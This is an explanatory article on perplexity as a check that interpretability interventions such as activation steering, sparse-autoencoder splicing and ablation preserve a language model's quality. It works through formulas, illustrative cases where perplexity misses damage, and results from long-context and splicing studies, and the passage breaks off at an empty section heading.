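# Perplexity as a test of whether an interpretability intervention preserves a language model's quality

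## What perplexity measures and how it is used to check a modified model

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a given text. The more probability the model gives to the words that actually come next, the lower the perplexity. Speech-recognition researchers at IBM introduced the measure in 1977, and it remains the standard way to score a language model independently of any one application.

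Perplexity has since gained a second use. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, often change a model's internals on purpose. They add something to its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it runs), rewrite some of its weights (the numbers set by training), or remove a part. Such a change is called an intervention. Researchers have to show that it altered what they intended and did not simply damage the model, and very often their evidence is that perplexity hardly changed.

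### From next-token prediction to perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Scoring an existing text uses only the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

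For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the log of those probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The general formula for cross-entropy sums over the whole vocabulary, but as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, point out, the "correct" distribution in this setting puts 1 on the actual next token and 0 on all others, so a single term survives. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

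$$\text{PPL} = e^{L} = p(x_1, \dots, x_n)^{-1/n}$$

The right-hand side is the same quantity written as the $n$-th root of one over the probability of the whole text. Taking the root keeps long texts from scoring worse merely because they are long.

Take the sentence "She opened the door", treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Context | Actual next token | Probability | Minus log probability |
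|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | She | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| She | opened | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| She opened | the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| She opened the | door | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The last column sums to 7.824. Dividing by four gives a loss of 1.956 nats and a perplexity of $e^{1.956}$, or about 7.07. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen evenly among about seven tokens at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *N-gram Language Models* with a toy language of three colour words. On the text "red red red red blue", a model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, while a model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and blue 0.1 has a perplexity of 1.89.

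Suppose an intervention halves the probability of "door", from 0.40 to 0.20, and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. The loss rises by $\ln 2 / 4$, or 0.173 nats, and perplexity rises 19%, from 7.07 to 8.41. A given difference in loss always corresponds to the same ratio of perplexities, whatever the starting point, so it is easy to compare papers that report loss with papers that report perplexity.

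Both numbers rely on a procedure called teacher forcing, in which the model gets the true preceding text at every position rather than its own earlier guesses. After "She", the model in the example may well have given most of its probability to "was" or "said", but the scoring program still records the 0.02 for "opened", supplies "opened" as context, and moves on. The term comes from training, where developers use the same procedure. Teacher forcing also makes scoring fast, because a modern model can process all the positions of a known text in one pass, whereas generating text takes a pass for every new token.

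Perplexities are only comparable when they are measured under the same conditions. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing models that split text into tokens differently. This matters less for interventions, since a model and its modified copy normally share a tokenizer, but the way the text is divided also affects the result. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so a long text has to be cut into windows, and tokens near the start of a window have little context. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used software library, reports that a large version of GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, when the windows do not overlap, and 16.44 when each window moves forward by half its length. A difference that large between an original and a modified model would count as a finding, so both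 have to be measured with the same windows.

### Six kinds of intervention

**Steering** pushes a model's behaviour in a chosen direction while the model runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer. They multiplied the difference by a strength coefficient and added it to the activations for a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

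**Splicing** tests a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation as a combination of a few learned features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the encoder as $\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{f}$ contains the feature values, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A decoder then uses $\mathbf{f}$ to approximate $\mathbf{x}$. The researcher replaces the original activation with this approximation and runs the rest of the model on it.

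**Factual editing** changes a model's weights so that it completes one statement differently, for instance by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit should also apply to other phrasings of the fact and leave unrelated facts unchanged. Turner and colleagues noted in 2023 that weight editing had known side effects on overall performance.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value. The component may be a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text). Researchers usually ablate a component to learn what it does from what goes wrong without it.

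**Compression** reduces the memory or compute needed to run a model. Pruning deletes weights or whole parts, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Most people who compress models aren't trying to understand them, but like interpretability researchers who modify a model, they claim that the result is as good as the original.

**Simplification** replaces part of a network's computation with something easier to analyse. A researcher might keep only an activation's components along a few directions, or swap each activation for the nearest of a small number of typical ones, and then study the simpler network as a stand-in for the original.

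In all six cases, the claim depends on the rest of the model still working. A model that outputs random characters writes no toxic sentences, so a fall in toxicity means little until someone has checked that the output is still language. If a model stops answering questions in French after a neuron is ablated, the neuron may have been involved in processing French, or the model may have stopped answering questions in any language. A spliced or simplified network that predicts text much worse than the original is poor evidence of how the original works, even if its features look easy to interpret.

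### Two measurements under one name

The perplexity a paper reports after an intervention can be either of two measurements. Reference-text perplexity is the modified model's perplexity on a fixed body of human-written text. Output perplexity is the perplexity that a second, unmodified model assigns to text the modified model generated.

Papers do not always distinguish between measuring a modified model's perplexity on existing text and using a separate model to score the text it generates. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) introduces perplexity as a measure of how accurately a language model predicts text, which suggests the first use, but then computes it with GPT-2, which is the second. Turner and colleagues used both, for different purposes. They compared the perplexity of GPT-2-XL with and without a steering vector for weddings on sentences from OpenWebText,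 a large collection of web pages. Steering lowered perplexity on sentences from wedding-related documents and left it about the same on the rest. In their sentiment experiments, where the task was to continue a film review with the opposite opinion, they scored the continuations with a separate model, GPT-3 davinci-002. The one competing method that was better at turning positive reviews negative had an output perplexity of 68.4, compared with 24.2 for their method on the same underlying model.

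Reference-text perplexity can detect when a model has become worse at predicting ordinary writing. Because every token has its own score, a researcher can split the text by topic to see where predictions got worse, as in the wedding experiment. Perplexity rises sharply when the damage is severe. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from fabricating answers and measured its perplexity on WikiText-2 at three strengths. Perplexity was 5.23, 7.28 and 13.85 with a direction derived from the last token of the prompt, and 7.99, 48.17 and 276 with the corresponding direction derived from the model's responses. Random vectors left perplexity near its baseline, so steering alone does not explain the increases. The check helps researchers choose between the two directions, and the only data it requires is a file of Wikipedia articles.

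Smaller damage shows up too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spliced reconstructions into nine models and measured the increase in loss over roughly 18,000 predictions per model. With standard SAEs it ranged from 0.080 nats in Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 in Pythia-6.9B, which works out at perplexity increases of about 8% and 27%. (Many SAE papers convert such figures into "loss recovered", the share of the loss caused by zeroing an activation that disappears when the reconstruction goes in instead.)

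Output perplexity is measured on the text that the steered model generates, which is what a reader would see. It can detect scrambled word order, broken grammar or strings of junk, because a competent second model gives such text low probability. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) scores all outputs with an external model, OLMo2-13B, because it isn't known in advance how a conditioning method changes the steered model's own probabilities. If the steered model scored its own text, the intervention could distort the score as well as the text.

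Output perplexity also depends on choices that reference-text perplexity does not involve: the prompts, how tokens are drawn, the length of the outputs and the model that scores them. It therefore means little without a baseline, so *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports the relative change between steered and unsteered text. Most authors treat high output perplexity as the bad sign, but *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) treats very low perplexity under GPT-2 as a sign of degraded text and sets a threshold to catch it.

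### KL divergence

A third measurement often appears next to these two. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the original model's whole next-token distribution $p$ with the modified model's distribution $q$ in the same context:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over many contexts.

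KL divergence differs from a change in loss because it does not depend on which token comes next in the text. Suppose that after "She opened the", from the earlier sentence, the original model gives "door" a probability of 0.40, "window" 0.35 and "letter" 0.25, and the intervention changes these to 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. If the next token is "door", the loss at that position rises by 0.693 nats. If it is "window", the loss does not change, and if it is "letter", the loss falls by 0.588 nats. The KL divergence is 0.130 nats in all three cases. It is the average of the three changes in loss, weighted by the original model's probabilities, and so equals the expected rise in loss if the original model had written the text.

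A difference in loss measures whether the modified model predicts human-written text better or worse than the original, while KL divergence measures how far its predictions have moved from the original's, whether or not they have improved. Computing KL divergence requires a context but no correct next token, so a researcher can do it at the end of a prompt that has no correct continuation. Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence, though only slightly in this example, to 0.126. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) puts the original model first, as above.

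*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which steers LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers, reports cross-entropy and KL divergence on a subset of OpenWebText. It uses both to measure how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour and to set the steering strength.

### Why perplexity became the default

The plainest reason to use perplexity is cost. Jurafsky and Martin write that the best test of a language model is to build it into an application and see whether the application improves, but that running large systems end to end is often very expensive. Perplexity is the standard substitute. A researcher who wants to try thirty steering strengths at each of twenty layers has six hundred models to check. Reference-text perplexity takes a forward pass over a fixed text for each model, and the library that Hugging Face documents returns the loss directly. Output perplexity takes more computation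 because the model has to generate text first, but it is still less expensive than paying people to read the results.

Perplexity also needs no labels, unlike a question-answering test, which needs questions with agreed answers, because the next word in the text is the answer. Jurafsky and Martin recommend testing a general-purpose model on a wide variety of texts. With no labels to write, a researcher can include legal prose, computer code or Portuguese just by adding files. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) named perplexity's strengths as being easy to compute and not being tied to a particular task, and looked for better measures that shared them.

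The most principled reason for using perplexity is that it matches the training objective. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the weights to minimise the loss from which perplexity is calculated. What a model learns at this stage, it learns because it helps to predict text, and many kinds of knowledge and skill help. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, it needs to know Virginia Woolf's name. If an intervention destroyed such abilities, the loss should rise on text that requires them. This argument applies best to models that have only been pretrained. Chat models go through further stages, including one in which developers reward the answers people prefer, and those stages don't aim to minimise the loss on web text.

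## How perplexity can stay almost the same while behaviour changes

Perplexity may barely change even when an intervention destroys an ability, because it is calculated from an average over the whole test text, and most of that text may not require the ability. Averaging is one of several reasons perplexity can stay almost the same, and each of the four calculations below isolates a different one. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

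### Illustration 1: a large change on very few tokens

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.300 nats on a test text, a perplexity of 9.97. An intervention adds 5 nats to the loss on 0.2% of the tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by only $0.002 \times 5 = 0.010$ nats, and perplexity rises from 9.97 to 10.07.

On the affected tokens, the true continuation has become $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely, so a probability of 0.9 has fallen to 0.006. Most readers would still accept the 1% increase in perplexity as harmless. Many abilities matter on far fewer than one token in five hundred. If a drug's name appears once in a hundred thousand tokens, an intervention could add 10 nats to the loss on that name and raise the average loss by only 0.0001 nats.

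### Illustration 2: gains and losses that cancel

Suppose instead that the intervention lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on half the tokens and raises it by 0.5 nats on the other half. The average loss and perplexity are unchanged, at 2.300 nats and 9.97. But the model now assigns the correct token 65% more probability where the loss fell and 39% less where it rose.

Improvements on some text are more likely to cancel losses on other text partly than exactly, but even partial cancellation makes a real loss look smaller than it is. Turner and colleagues could see what their wedding vector did because they split the test sentences by topic. A single average would have mixed the improvement on wedding documents with any changes elsewhere. There is more scope for cancellation in chat models, because an intervention could make them better at predicting web pages but worse at answering questions. Changes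 in test answers can also cancel, and compressed models sometimes keep their accuracy while many individual answers flip between right and wrong.

### Illustration 3: a change among the tokens that do not come next

Three tokens could follow a certain context. The original model gives a probability of 0.4 to the one that actually comes next in the text, and 0.5 and 0.1 to the two others. After the intervention the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The loss at this position is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.916$ nats both times. But the most probable token has changed, so a program that always writes the most probable token (a method called greedy decoding) now writes a different word, and the rest of its answer continues from there. The KL divergence does register the change:

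$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.4} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

Measuring loss on a long text would often reveal a change like this one, because similar contexts recur. If people continued them in the proportions that the original model predicts, the loss would rise by 0.64 nats on average. The rise is zero only if the second and third tokens occur equally often, say 30% of the time each. In that case the original model overestimates one of them and the modified model overestimates the other by the same amount. So this kind of change is easiest to miss where the original model's predictions were already poor.

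### Illustration 4: errors that accumulate as the model writes

Under teacher forcing, a bad prediction at one position does not affect the next, but when a model generates text, its mistakes stay in the context. Suppose the original model has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something that ruins the answer, such as a wrong digit in a calculation. An intervention raises that chance to 1% and reduces the probabilities of all acceptable tokens in proportion. Each acceptable token is now $0.990/0.999$ times as likely as before, which adds about 0.009 nats to the loss and raises perplexity from 9.97 to 10.06. If the errors are independent, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without such an error falls from $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, to $0.99^{1000}$, or 0.004%.

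Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, give a more general account of the gap between scoring and writing. Let $\epsilon$ be the average amount by which a model's loss per token exceeds that of an ideal predictor, in contexts that the ideal predictor wrote. Perplexity measures this quantity, apart from a constant. Now let the model write its own context for $T$ tokens and add up the excess loss along the way. The total $\mathcal{R}$ lies within these bounds:

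$$T\epsilon \le \mathcal{R} \le T^2\epsilon$$

The lower bound applies when errors don't compound, and the upper bound applies when each error makes all later ones worse. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ by up to a factor of $T$ in how much error accumulates in the text they generate.

In practice the factor was much smaller. Arora and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 continue 50-token prompts from Wikipedia articles to a length of up to 512 tokens, using a fine-tuned GPT-2 as a stand-in for the ideal predictor. The total excess was 61% above the lower bound with greedy decoding and 39% above it with ordinary random sampling, while the worst case for 512 tokens would be 512 times the lower bound. The errors did compound, and the excess grew with length, but much more slowly than in the worst case.

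The independence assumption is also open to dispute. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, 2025) argues that reliability over long outputs depends on a few decision points, so the chance of a correct answer falls more slowly than exponentially, and stops falling if the number of decision points stops growing. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a later paper in the same series, puts the share of tokens that are decision points at 5–10%. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 tokens in the illustration are decision points and that the two error rates apply only to those. The chance of a clean answer then falls from 95% to 61%, which is far milder than when the rates apply to every token. But the rise in loss also shrinks, to less than 0.0005 nats, so perplexity would be an even worse guide to the damage.

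### A theorem about copying

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that for a broad class of language models, dilution of the kind in Illustration 1 has to occur somewhere. They use a task in which success is easy to define. The model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol, and has to write the same string again. The theorem makes four assumptions:

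- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Its position encoding is *compact*: the numbers that tell the model where a token stands stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets. Most encodings in common use meet this condition.
- The model writes by greedy decoding.
- No token's probability falls below some fixed floor, so one mistake can add only a limited amount of loss.
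- There is an infinite string $\alpha$ of which the model can copy every opening stretch, and it gives each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than one half.

Then, for every sufficiently large length $N$, the model copies some other string $\beta$ of that length wrongly, while its log-perplexity on $\beta$ (the same thing as the loss) stays below $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ plus any small margin chosen in advance. If the model copies $\alpha$ with complete certainty, its log-perplexity on these failed strings approaches zero, the score for perfect prediction, as they get longer.

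The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to any two prompts of equal length that end in the same token. For any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, if the prompts differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, the model's two next-token distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The value of $\delta$ depends on the model but not on the length of the prompts.

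Suppose we flip one bit in a long stretch of $\alpha$ to get $\beta$. If the string is long enough, one bit is a smaller fraction of it than $\delta$. Both prompts end in the stop symbol, so the model's predictions for the first bit of the copy are almost identical, and given $\beta$ it writes the first bit of $\alpha$. The two prompts then end in the same token again, so the same reasoning applies at each step, and the model writes the whole of $\alpha$. This copy of $\beta$ has exactly one wrong bit, and the model predicts the other bits correctly with nearly the same confidence as before. If the probability floor is one in a million, the loss on the wrong bit is at most 13.8 nats, which adds at most 0.0014 nats to the average over a string of 10,000 bits.

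The paper's log-perplexity conditions each bit on the model's own earlier output, whereas the usual one conditions it on the true string (teacher forcing). This difference has little effect on the result. With teacher forcing, the continuity argument would fail at one extra position, the bit right after the flipped one, because the last tokens of the two prompts differ there. The log-loss on that bit is also bounded, so its contribution to the average is negligible over a long string.

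Veličković and colleagues also consider random sampling, where the model can miscopy even $\alpha$ by chance. The probability of at least one error is at most $N\gamma$. When $N\gamma$ is small and the string is long enough for continuity to apply, the model will most likely still write $\alpha$ in response to $\beta$. Training doesn't easily fix this, because the gradient, like the loss, is an average over tokens, and it shrinks as the loss does.

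The theorem guarantees that such failures exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are or how long the strings must be. A copy with one wrong bit in 10,000 counts as a failure, which is a more appropriate standard for reproducing an account number than for summarising a novel.

Experiments suggest that the effect appears at modest lengths. Pasten and colleagues gave several models a string of 190 zeros to continue, then randomly altered some of the zeros, but never the last. When they altered only one, no model's next token changed in any of 100 trials. Alterations near the end had the most effect and early ones almost none. The models became much more sensitive when the attention formula was changed to depend on the length of the text. This fits the theory, because the theorem depends on certain quantities staying bounded.

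Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros that ends in a 1, at increasing lengths. They used a small transformer trained only to copy, on strings of up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. For both models, the log-perplexities of the two strings got closer as the strings got longer, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The Gemma results are noisy because the model has a vocabulary far larger than three symbols and is poor at counting. It sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn before the string was complete, which disturbed both the probabilities and the perplexities, so Veličković and colleagues added dashed lines to the plots to show the overall trends. The experiment is a reasonable check that the mechanism operates in a real model, but it covers only one pair of strings.

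### Trading accuracy for confidence

The copying theorem depends on averaging over many tokens. Veličković and colleagues also look at what the log score does when there is only one token to predict. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right with frequency $a$, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, $1-\gamma$. Its log-perplexity is then

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

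Suppose two models answer questions that each have two possible answers. The first is right 90% of the time and gives each answer it chooses a probability of 60%, so its log-perplexity is $0.9 \times 0.511 + 0.1 \times 0.916 = 0.551$. The second is right only 78% of the time but gives each answer it chooses a probability of 80%, so its log-perplexity is $0.78 \times 0.223 + 0.22 \times 1.609 = 0.528$. The second model has the better (lower) log-perplexity even though it is less accurate.

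By the same formula, a model with 80% confidence has the same perplexity as the 90%-accurate one when it is right about 76.3% of the time. An intervention that raised confidence from 60% to 80% could therefore more than double the share of wrong answers, from 10% to nearly 24%, without changing perplexity.

Perplexity can also rise when a model becomes more accurate. A model that guesses at random between two options with 60% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.714. If it becomes right 70% of the time but 90% confident, its log-perplexity rises to 0.765. At 90% confidence, it would have to be right about 72% of the time to match its old score, and the accuracy needed approaches 100% as confidence approaches certainty.

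The log score is working as intended here. For a given accuracy, it is best when the model's confidence equals its accuracy, a property called calibration. The 90%-accurate model scores worse because its confidence is far below its accuracy. If it were 90% confident, its log-perplexity would be 0.325, and it would score much better than the other model. Someone who uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which answers to send to a human for checking, has good reason to care about calibration, but someone who reads only the answers does not.

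Real models vary in confidence from one question to the next, so Veličković and colleagues tested the idea on parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 across the saved copies, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, which are out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data), the correlation was positive, so copies with better perplexity tended to be less accurate. The copy with the highest accuracy on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities there and was also among the most confident. The researchers chose parity because transformers are known to struggle with it on longer strings, so the experiment shows that this reversal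 can happen out of distribution, but not how often it does.

The paper does not test interventions. Its copying theorem compares two inputs to one model, and its parity experiment compares one model at different stages of training. But a modified model and its original are two predictors scored on the same text, so two results apply to them directly: the formula for accuracy and confidence, and the arithmetic showing that one high-loss mistake has less effect on perplexity in a longer text. The continuity theorem covers small changes to the prompt and does not limit the effect of small changes to a model's activations or weights. The values of the parity correlations don't carry over to interventions, but the correlations are still a reason to be careful with perplexity when the test text is unlike the text the model will be used on.

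### Is averaging at fault, or the log score?

Researchers had met the same problem in work on long documents before the copying theorem. Developers who extend the amount of text a model can read at once often cite low perplexity on long texts as evidence of success, but many of these models do badly on tasks that require information from far back in the text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, an early paper on the mismatch, suggested that perplexity may mostly reflect how well a model uses nearby words.

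In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that perplexity is a poor measure of long-context ability because it averages over too many tokens unrelated to that ability, not because the log score itself is flawed. Their first evidence comes from LongEval, a test in which the model has to find the number registered under a given name in a long list. Most of each answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the list. For two models, at prompt lengths from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number's tokens correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the remaining tokens had almost no relation to it.

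Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues built a method to find them. They compute the probability of each token twice, once with the whole preceding text $l_i$ and once with only a short stretch $s_i$ just before the token, and take the difference of the logs:

$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid l_i) - \log P(x_i \mid s_i)$$

A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions. Its long-short difference must be above 2, which means the full text makes it at least 7.4 times as likely. Its log probability with the full text must also be above −2, which is a probability of about 0.135. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full text. Together, the two conditions separated answer tokens from the rest of LongEval's answers with 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens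 had a difference above 2.

The resulting measure, LongPPL, is perplexity computed over only the key tokens. Fang and colleagues calculated it on the government reports for a range of models and compared it with the models' scores on three tests of long-context ability. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure has a correlation near −1. The correlations were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 for LongPPL, and −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 for ordinary perplexity on the same reports.

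LongPPL needs a separate model that handles long texts well to pick the key tokens. When each model picked its own, LongPPL no longer distinguished strong models from weak ones. The key tokens also don't suit every purpose. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out short chains of reasoning with Gemma-3 4B, and two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

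In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) dispute that ordinary perplexity is a poor measure of long-context ability. They suspect that earlier studies found no correlation because those studies compared models with different origins and training data. When they extended a single model, Llama-2-7B, by about ten different methods, perplexity generally tracked performance on long-context tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites this kind of result, along with perplexity on key tokens, as having restored confidence in perplexity. The design is closer to interpretability research than a comparison of unrelated models is, because every model is a modified copy of the same original.

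The study's results nevertheless include large exceptions. Two methods, PI and YaRN, have the same perplexity (5.85) in its overview, but on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, PI scores 57.66 and YaRN 36.95. The method LM-Infinite is a more instructive case. It involves no retraining and lets each token draw only on the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, so most of a long document is out of reach. The table compares it with NTK-32K, which retrains the model on long texts and keeps the whole document within reach. The perplexities in the table were measured on books.

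| Length of text (tokens) | LM-Infinite, perplexity | NTK-32K, perplexity | LM-Infinite, RULER score | NTK-32K, RULER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6.30 | 6.32 | 81.05 | 86.58 |
| 8,000 | 6.25 | 6.09 | 30.01 | 77.75 |
| 16,000 | 6.45 | 5.92 | 18.02 | 70.01 |
| 32,000 | 6.71 | 5.79 | 12.34 | 59.42 |

Between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, LM-Infinite's perplexity improves slightly while its RULER score falls by more than half. Most methods score lower on RULER as the text gets longer, but NTK-32K loses only 9 points over the same range. Perplexity does rank the two methods correctly from 8,000 tokens on, which is what Lu and colleagues mean by a correlation. But a researcher who had only LM-Infinite's perplexities would have wrongly concluded that the model still worked at 8,000 tokens.

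Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, report a similar case with arithmetic. They filled long texts with sums and their results and applied position interpolation (the PI of the previous comparison), which rescales token positions so that longer texts fit. On the later part of a text of 16,384 tokens, Llama-2-7B's perplexity fell from over 100 to 15.38, but the model still got few answers exactly right. Its perplexity on the answers alone was about 16, worse than the 10 that picking digits at random would give. In the first 2,048 tokens, where the unmodified model works normally, position interpolation raised perplexity from 2.09 to 18.37. Perplexity is therefore misleading here only if the baseline is the unmodified model at full length, where it no longer works.

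Veličković and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues that averaging is a problem. Their own copying theorem depends almost entirely on it, and they expect LongPPL to be less affected because it averages over far fewer tokens. But they also blame the log score, because the trade-off between accuracy and confidence arises even with a single token.

The two explanations account for different failures. LongPPL prevents dilution by averaging only over key tokens, but it still uses log probabilities, so a model can make up for wrong answers on those tokens with greater confidence in the right ones. Scoring by the share of all tokens predicted correctly, rather than by log probability, would remove the effect of confidence but not the dilution. If the model in Illustration 1 got every affected token wrong, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points.

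### Perplexity one token at a time

Token-level perplexity is one over the probability that a model gives to a single token. Researchers who modify a model also have the original, so they can compare the two token by token, subtracting one model's loss from the other's at every position in the same text. In Illustration 1, sorting the positions by the size of the change would put the damaged tokens at the top. In Illustration 2, a histogram of the changes would have one peak at −0.5 and another at +0.5. The swap in Illustration 3 would still not appear, because the probability of the true token is the same before and after. Finding it requires comparing the full probability distributions.

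Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, used token-level scores to find which tokens a difference in perplexity comes from. Their sentence pairs differ in one or a few "pivotal" tokens, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". For each pair, they wrote one prompt that labels the two sentences correctly and one that swaps the labels. A model passes if the correct prompt has the lower perplexity. If it passes for the expected reason, most of the difference in perplexity should come from the pivotal tokens.

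They first checked the method on lists of nonsense words that each contained one real word. As expected, that word accounted for most of the difference. They then tested four open models, with three to seven billion parameters each, on grammar, ambiguity and stereotypes. The pivotal tokens mattered more than other tokens, but they accounted for at most half of the difference in the two grammar tasks, and for all of it in only some of the ambiguous sentences. Part of the rest came from tokens with no obvious connection to the task, including the full stop at the end of a sentence. Across tasks, a model's accuracy was not correlated with the share of the difference that came from the pivotal tokens.

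Prins and colleagues compared prompts without modifying the models, and they caution that their results cover few datasets and may depend on how the prompts are worded. In some tasks it is also unclear which tokens ought to matter, because a stereotype, for example, can depend on the meaning of a whole sentence. Still, their result complicates using perplexity to confirm an intended effect, as well as using it to rule out damage. If steering towards wedding talk lowers the loss on sentences about weddings, the improvement may come from "bride" and "vows" or from commas, and the average loss is the same in either case.

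## Sparse autoencoder reconstructions put back into a model

Splicing replaces a model's activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it. Unlike the other interventions, it is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, since the features would then contain everything the later layers need. Researchers who steer a model want different behaviour and use perplexity to check for side effects. In splicing, any rise in the loss is the main result of the test, and researchers disagree about how to judge its size.

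### The splicing test and loss recovered

The test usually takes three runs over the same text:

1. Run the original model and record its loss, $L_{\text{orig}}$.
2. Run it again, but at one chosen layer replace the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at every position with the SAE's reconstruction of it. Let the remaining layers run, and record the loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$.
3. Run it a third time with zeros in place of $\mathbf{x}$, and record $L_{\text{zero}}$.

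The difference $L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}$ is the splice cost, in nats. Loss recovered turns it into a fraction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

A score of 1 means splicing in the reconstruction left the loss unchanged, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction was no better than replacing the activations with zeros.

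The third run is the weak point. Most SAEs are trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Setting it to zero halfway through a model erases everything the earlier layers computed about the text. The later layers then get the same input at every position, so their predictions cannot depend on the text. The loss can easily be higher than that of a uniform guess, which is 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

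In a hypothetical example, a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, which rises to 12.0 when activations are replaced with zeros and to 2.4 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. Loss recovered is $(12.0 - 2.4)/(12.0 - 2.0)$, or 96%, but perplexity rises from 7.4 to 11.0, an increase of 49%. Because the original and zero-ablation losses differ by 10 nats, each percentage point of loss not recovered adds 0.1 nats, so a score of 95% would mean a 65% increase in perplexity.

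The same increase in loss from splicing also gives different scores with different baselines. If replacing the activation with its average value instead of zero raised the loss only to 5.0, the score would be 87%. If the SAE reconstructed the output of just one layer, and zeroing that output raised the loss only to 2.5, a spliced loss of 2.4 would score 20%. Loss recovered is therefore comparable across papers only when they use the same model, the same place in the model and the same baseline. Readers can't work out the increase in loss in nats from the percentage alone.

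### Measuring the loss in training compute

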